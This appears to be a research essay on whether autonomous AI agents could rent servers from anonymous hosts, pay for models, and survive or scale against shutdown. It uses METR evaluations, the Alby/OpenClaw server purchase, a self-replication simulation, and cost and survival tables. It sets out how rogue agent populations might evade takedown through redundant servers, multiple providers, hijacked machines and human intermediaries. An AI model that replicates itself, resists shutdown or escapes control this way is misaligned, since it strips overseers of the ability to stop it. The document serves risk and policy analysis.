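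METR's later work has concentrated on whether agents are competent enough to do this. In November 2025 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and estimated that it could succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes. Even when it extrapolated the trend aggressively, METR expected that task length to stay below 20 hours for the next six months. It called rogue replication by such agents very unlikely in that period, because they would have to withstand police and fraud-prevention teams. It also noted that agents able to solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

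*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from METR's result for the earlier GPT-5, which it says is well below a threshold of tasks that take weeks. It says agents still fall short at passing identity checks, setting up deployments that last, and getting past realistic security. A host that skips identity checks removes only the first of these obstacles.

The six months ended in spring 2026, and agents have improved since. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they now complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to check. They remain much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent. An agent would need those skills badly to acquire a thousand servers, but may hardly need them to rent a single server from a host that skips identity checks, as long as it attracts no complaints.

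METR does not appear to have withdrawn its 2024 finding about computing power, but critics think it would be easier to stop agents from renting computing power than from earning money. Fraud has victims everywhere and police have never been good at preventing it, whereas large amounts of computing power come from companies that governments can find and regulate. A population of agents big enough to do a lot of work would also be easier to notice. It would have far less hardware than the AI companies, so its models would fall behind unless those companies slowed down.

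Defenders of the analysis reply that GPUs are widespread, in gaming computers as well as data centres, and that nobody tracks most of them. Agents could pay people to buy or rent them, and could work in separate groups so that discovering one wouldn't expose the rest. The defenders claim that agents of roughly human ability would be hard to eliminate completely, but generally not that they could rival a large company's share of the world's GPUs. The critics' argument is strongest against agents reaching that scale, so the two sides disagree less than it seems.

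Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, goes further and calls self-sovereign agents inevitable. One of his reasons is that customers pay for the same abilities an agent needs to support itself. Another is that some people, a few of them well-resourced, have told him they intend to release swarms of such agents. He expects swarms to spread over dozens of cloud companies, which would make them very hard to dismantle.

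Ball is much less certain about how many agents will operate independently. He expects agents to compete for online odd jobs until the pay covers little more than their running costs, and he thinks independence may be profitable for few of them. His claim of inevitability therefore covers survival, and perhaps persistence, but not scale. His policy proposal makes a similar distinction, protecting anonymous speech but not allowing anonymous accounts with access to large-scale computing.

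### Agents that have reportedly bought their own servers

The best-known case involves an agent built on the open-source framework OpenClaw. Alby (2026), a company that makes Bitcoin wallet software, announced that the agent had created a "child" bot and paid for its own infrastructure. The agent used the Lightning network, a system for fast, small Bitcoin transfers, to pay LNVPS, which rents virtual servers, and PayPerQ, which sells access to AI models. Alby described these as the first autonomous purchases by an AI at either company.

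The purchase is easy to believe, since models could already choose a server and send a bitcoin payment in simulations in early 2025. How independently the agent acted is less clear. Alby calls the event an experiment in its announcement, but doesn't say who funded the wallet, who set up the agent or what instructions it had. Alby also has an interest in the story because it sells the means of payment.

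Under Alby's general instructions for OpenClaw, a person creates a connection to a wallet and gives it to the agent. One sample command sets up a connection with a monthly budget of 50,000 satoshis, or €25 at a price of €50,000 per bitcoin. If the experiment followed this pattern, a person supplied the money and could have cut it off at any time. Nobody seems to have published payment records or server logs that would show whether the experiment did. It is also unclear how long the child ran, whether it earned anything and whether it could have replaced its server after a suspension.

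Dogariu and Pouwelse describe their video-sharing program, EternalSeedBox, as the first self-replicating economic agent to acquire physical infrastructure through a commercial market. But their reported results come from a simulation in which every "server" was a container on one workstation. The design also relies on a human operator to create the first wallet, buy credit from the server marketplace SporeStack, rent the first server and install the program. If a server is about to shut down and can't find any other member of the fleet, it sends its remaining bitcoin to the operator.

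Qu and colleagues mention an earlier project, Spore.fun, in which agents could reproduce and compete with one another. They add that most agents of this kind are fragile because they depend on a single source of income, typically the launch of a memecoin. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites experiments in which models created a live copy of themselves, but the copy ran on the same machine, so the models did not have to buy anything.

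In each of these cases, people either started the agent or set up the conditions for it to copy itself. Agents have shown little sign yet of trying to leave on their own initiative. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as the measured ability rose steeply. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, after METR wrote this, did not look for other computers to run on. The first agents to run for long on rented servers will probably be released on purpose by somebody who gives them some money to start.

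### The income one agent needs

Such an agent has to pay for its model and its server, and it loses prepaid rent whenever a host suspends it. If suspensions come on average halfway through a month that the agent has already paid for, its monthly cost is roughly

cost = model + rent + *n* × (rent ÷ 2 + setup fee)

where *n* is the average number of suspensions per month. The MaxiDed records suggest about 0.05 for a customer who attracts few complaints, or one suspension every 20 months, and about 0.2 for one with the riskiest uses, or one every five months. The last column of the table assumes an agent that provokes a suspension every month.

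The other assumptions come from prices given earlier. A small virtual server costs $10 a month, and access to a model costs $1 per hour of work. Dedicated servers have a setup fee of half a month's rent, and virtual servers have none. The GPU price is what Cloudzy probably charges per month for its cheapest plan.

| Agent | One suspension in 20 months | One in 5 months | One a month |
|---|---|---|---|
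| API-dependent, model works a tenth of the time | $82 | $83 | $87 |
| API-dependent, model works constantly | $730 | $731 | $735 |
| Self-hosting, 64 GB server without a GPU | $204 | $233 | $388 |
| Self-hosting, one 24 GB GPU | $798 | $857 | $1,169 |
| Self-hosting, 768 GB server without a GPU | about $2,400 | about $2,800 | about $4,600 |

These figures leave out transaction fees, failed attempts and the income an agent loses while it is offline. The formula also gives slightly low results when suspensions are frequent.

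For an API-dependent agent that works constantly, the server is less than 2 percent of the cost, so lost rent is trivial. A self-hosting agent on a dedicated server pays twice the advertised rent if it loses the server every month. The blog-writing agent's income, about $870 a month if it lasted, would cover the cost of most setups in the table, though an agent running a model small enough for the 64 GB server might earn less.

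By these figures, suspensions also do little to discourage crime. If an API-dependent agent turns from honest work to fraud and goes from one suspension in 20 months to one a month, its costs rise by about $5. On the 64 GB server they rise by $184, which might deter an agent that could earn only a little more from fraud. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent seeking steady revenue could drift into illegal work without anyone intending it. The hosts' penalties would do little to prevent this.

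Income alone doesn't keep an agent with one server running. If suspensions occur at random, the chance of getting through a year without a suspension is e^(−12*n*). A second server helps a lot if a different upstream provider owns it. The right-hand column assumes the surviving copy replaces the lost one after a day.

| Suspensions per server | Chance of surviving a year on one server | On two servers |
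|---|---|---|
| One in 20 months | 55% | over 99% |
| One in 5 months | 9% | 97% |
| One a month | almost none | 48% |

The two-server figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that the suspensions are unrelated. If a payment processor stopped serving the agent's wallet, or an AI company closed the agent's account, both copies would be affected at once. A second small server costs an API-dependent agent only about $10 a month, but a full spare can double a self-hosting agent's rent.

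An agent could therefore get the hosting it needs to survive, but it may not be able to earn several hundred dollars a month for a year. It wouldn't have to if it had a generous human backer.

### Keeping a population alive

A population of agents has to keep replacing the servers it loses. If each server lasts five months on average, 1,000 agents need 200 new servers a month. MaxiDed averaged about 160 leases a month across all its customers, so a population that large would have to use several hosts or become the main customer of one. A population of 100 would need only 20 replacements a month, which one host of MaxiDed's size could easily supply. There are enough small servers for either population, but the larger one would be more conspicuous, especially if its orders looked alike.

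Copying also doesn't create any money. In Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulation, a server cost €98 for 30 days, so their €10,000 bought about 3,060 days of server time, however many servers shared it. The fleet started all its 33 servers in the first 25 days, and after that it could only spend its remaining funds. To last, a population must earn at least enough to rent all its servers, and an API-dependent population needs much more because it also pays for models. By the estimates above, 1,000 such agents working constantly would need about $730,000 a month.

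Their simulation with income avoided this problem by design. The total payment rose with the number of servers, so each server could expect about the same income however many there were. The researchers also set the income at ten times the rent, partly because their test network lost about half of the payments. If Ball is right that agents would bid down the price of their own work, income per copy would fall as the population grew. Growth would stop once an additional copy could no longer pay for itself, even if no host suspended a copy.

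The simulation also didn't include hosts suspending servers. Servers shut down when their money ran out. They all came through SporeStack, and Dogariu and Pouwelse acknowledge that the fleet had no second supplier if SporeStack had an outage. Their result shows that software can manage growth under favourable conditions, but not whether copies would appear faster than a determined opponent removed them.

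METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers some indirect evidence about such an opponent. METR examined whether agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not have kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected the agents' ability to resist shutdown to increase substantially within months.

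The companies could withdraw from the exercise without METR disclosing it, and could remove private information from the report, so the public evidence may be incomplete. The evidence also concerns AI companies' internal systems, where each company controls its own machines and can search them all. No one has that power over hundreds of hosts in dozens of countries, so agents renting servers on the open market would face weaker opposition, though they would have to pay for the servers.

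A population of about a hundred API-dependent agents therefore looks possible if several AI suppliers tolerate it and its work is lawful. If it depended on a single supplier, it could disappear within hours. Agents that ran their own models on machines without GPUs would avoid that risk, but they would be slower and weaker, and perhaps earn too little to pay for their own replacements.

### Running strong models at scale

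Revenue at MaxiDed, an abuse-tolerant host, averaged about $460,000 a year, or about $52.50 an hour. With that money, its customers could have rented roughly 21 GPUs continuously at $2.50 per GPU per hour.

At DigitalOcean's more current prices, from early 2026, MaxiDed's entire revenue would pay for 15 Nvidia H200s at $3.44 an hour each, or 26 of AMD's MI300Xs at $1.99. If an anonymous host charged 50 percent more for the H200, the revenue would pay for 10. A normal high-end server holds eight such cards, so these figures amount to between one and about three servers.

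Running the test figure of 1,000 agents would take 20 servers with eight H200 GPUs each, assuming 50 agents share a server. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about 630 GB in practice. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory between them, which leaves roughly 500 GB for the agents' working text, or about 10 GB per agent. The 160 GPUs would cost about $4.8 million a year at DigitalOcean's price, more than ten times MaxiDed's annual revenue.

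The result depends heavily on how many agents can share a server. If each agent worked with so much text that only 10 could share a server, the population would need 800 GPUs and about $24 million a year. A thousand of the large servers without GPUs would cost even more, about $28 million a year, and most of the agents would probably work more slowly.

MaxiDed's revenue is only a rough guide to what the market could support, because it measures what one host's customers chose to spend on ordinary servers. Virtualine accounted for roughly a fifth of the illicit money traced to bulletproof hosts in 2026. If MaxiDed had held a fifth of its own market, the whole market would have been worth about $2.3 million a year. That would rent about 76 H200s, still less than half of what the 1,000 agents need.

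More importantly, agents would bring new money, and the $4.8 million is large only in relation to today's anonymous hosts. It comes to about $400 a month for each agent, which is less than an API-dependent agent pays for a model that works constantly. The blog-writing agent earned enough to cover its share twice, though the market for blog posts wouldn't support a thousand agents at that rate.

The hardware now on offer is another obstacle. An agent would have to split the model across three of Cloudzy's largest GPU servers and send data between them for every token. This is possible but slow, and losing one server would stop the model.

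Sharing makes GPUs affordable, but it also puts 50 agents on one machine. A population that shared efficiently would run on 20 expensive servers, which a few hosts could switch off. Spreading out would be safer, but the agents would then pay for mostly idle hardware. The same number of agents could spread over 1,000 cheap servers if they relied on an API, but the AI company would then be the weak point. This supports the critics' argument that it is easier to stop agents from operating at scale than to stop them from surviving.

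### Other sources of computing power

Even if a government required every host in this market to identify its customers, agents could still have other places to run. The effect of the requirement would depend on how well those places could replace these hosts.

Mainstream clouds have by far the most suitable hardware, but an agent would usually need a borrowed identity to use it. The 20 GPU servers in the estimate above would require only a few accounts with high limits, but they would cost about $400,000 a month. A new customer trying to spend that much would attract attention from salespeople as well as fraud teams. Ball's proposal to ban anonymous access to large-scale computing would mostly affect purchases of this size.

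Peer-to-peer markets, where people rent out their own GPUs, best fit the defenders' description of scattered hardware. A typical gaming card with 24 GB of memory can run a 27-billion-parameter model at useful speed, but not a trillion-parameter one. The owner can unplug the machine at any time, and the marketplace can close the renter's account. These markets would suit a small self-hosting agent better than most offshore hosts because they specialize in GPUs.

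An agent pays no rent on hijacked machines, which removes the main obstacle in the survival estimate. Palisade's researchers expect that even people with few resources may soon be able to release agents that spread this way. But most hijacked computers lack the memory to run a strong model. Those that have it are expensive, and their owners are more likely to notice when someone else uses them. The victim of a break-in also has more reason to investigate than a host who is being paid for the server.

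An agent inside an AI company can reach the most powerful machines without paying for them. METR's findings suggest that in early 2026 it could have used them briefly and on a small scale. It might later need to move outside the company. A small anonymous server could hold its program but could not run a leading model at a useful speed.

These hosts therefore matter more for getting agents started than for limiting how far they can grow. They offer a cheap, inconspicuous first server without a human accomplice, and no alternative quite matches that. Closing them would make survival harder for agents that have money but no human helper, and would slow a population that has to replace its servers every few months. It would have little effect on how large agents' operations could become, because agents seeking 160 GPUs would already have to look elsewhere. That would change if anonymous hosts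 began renting out many eight-GPU servers, so their GPU stock is a better warning sign than the number of hosts that accept cryptocurrency.
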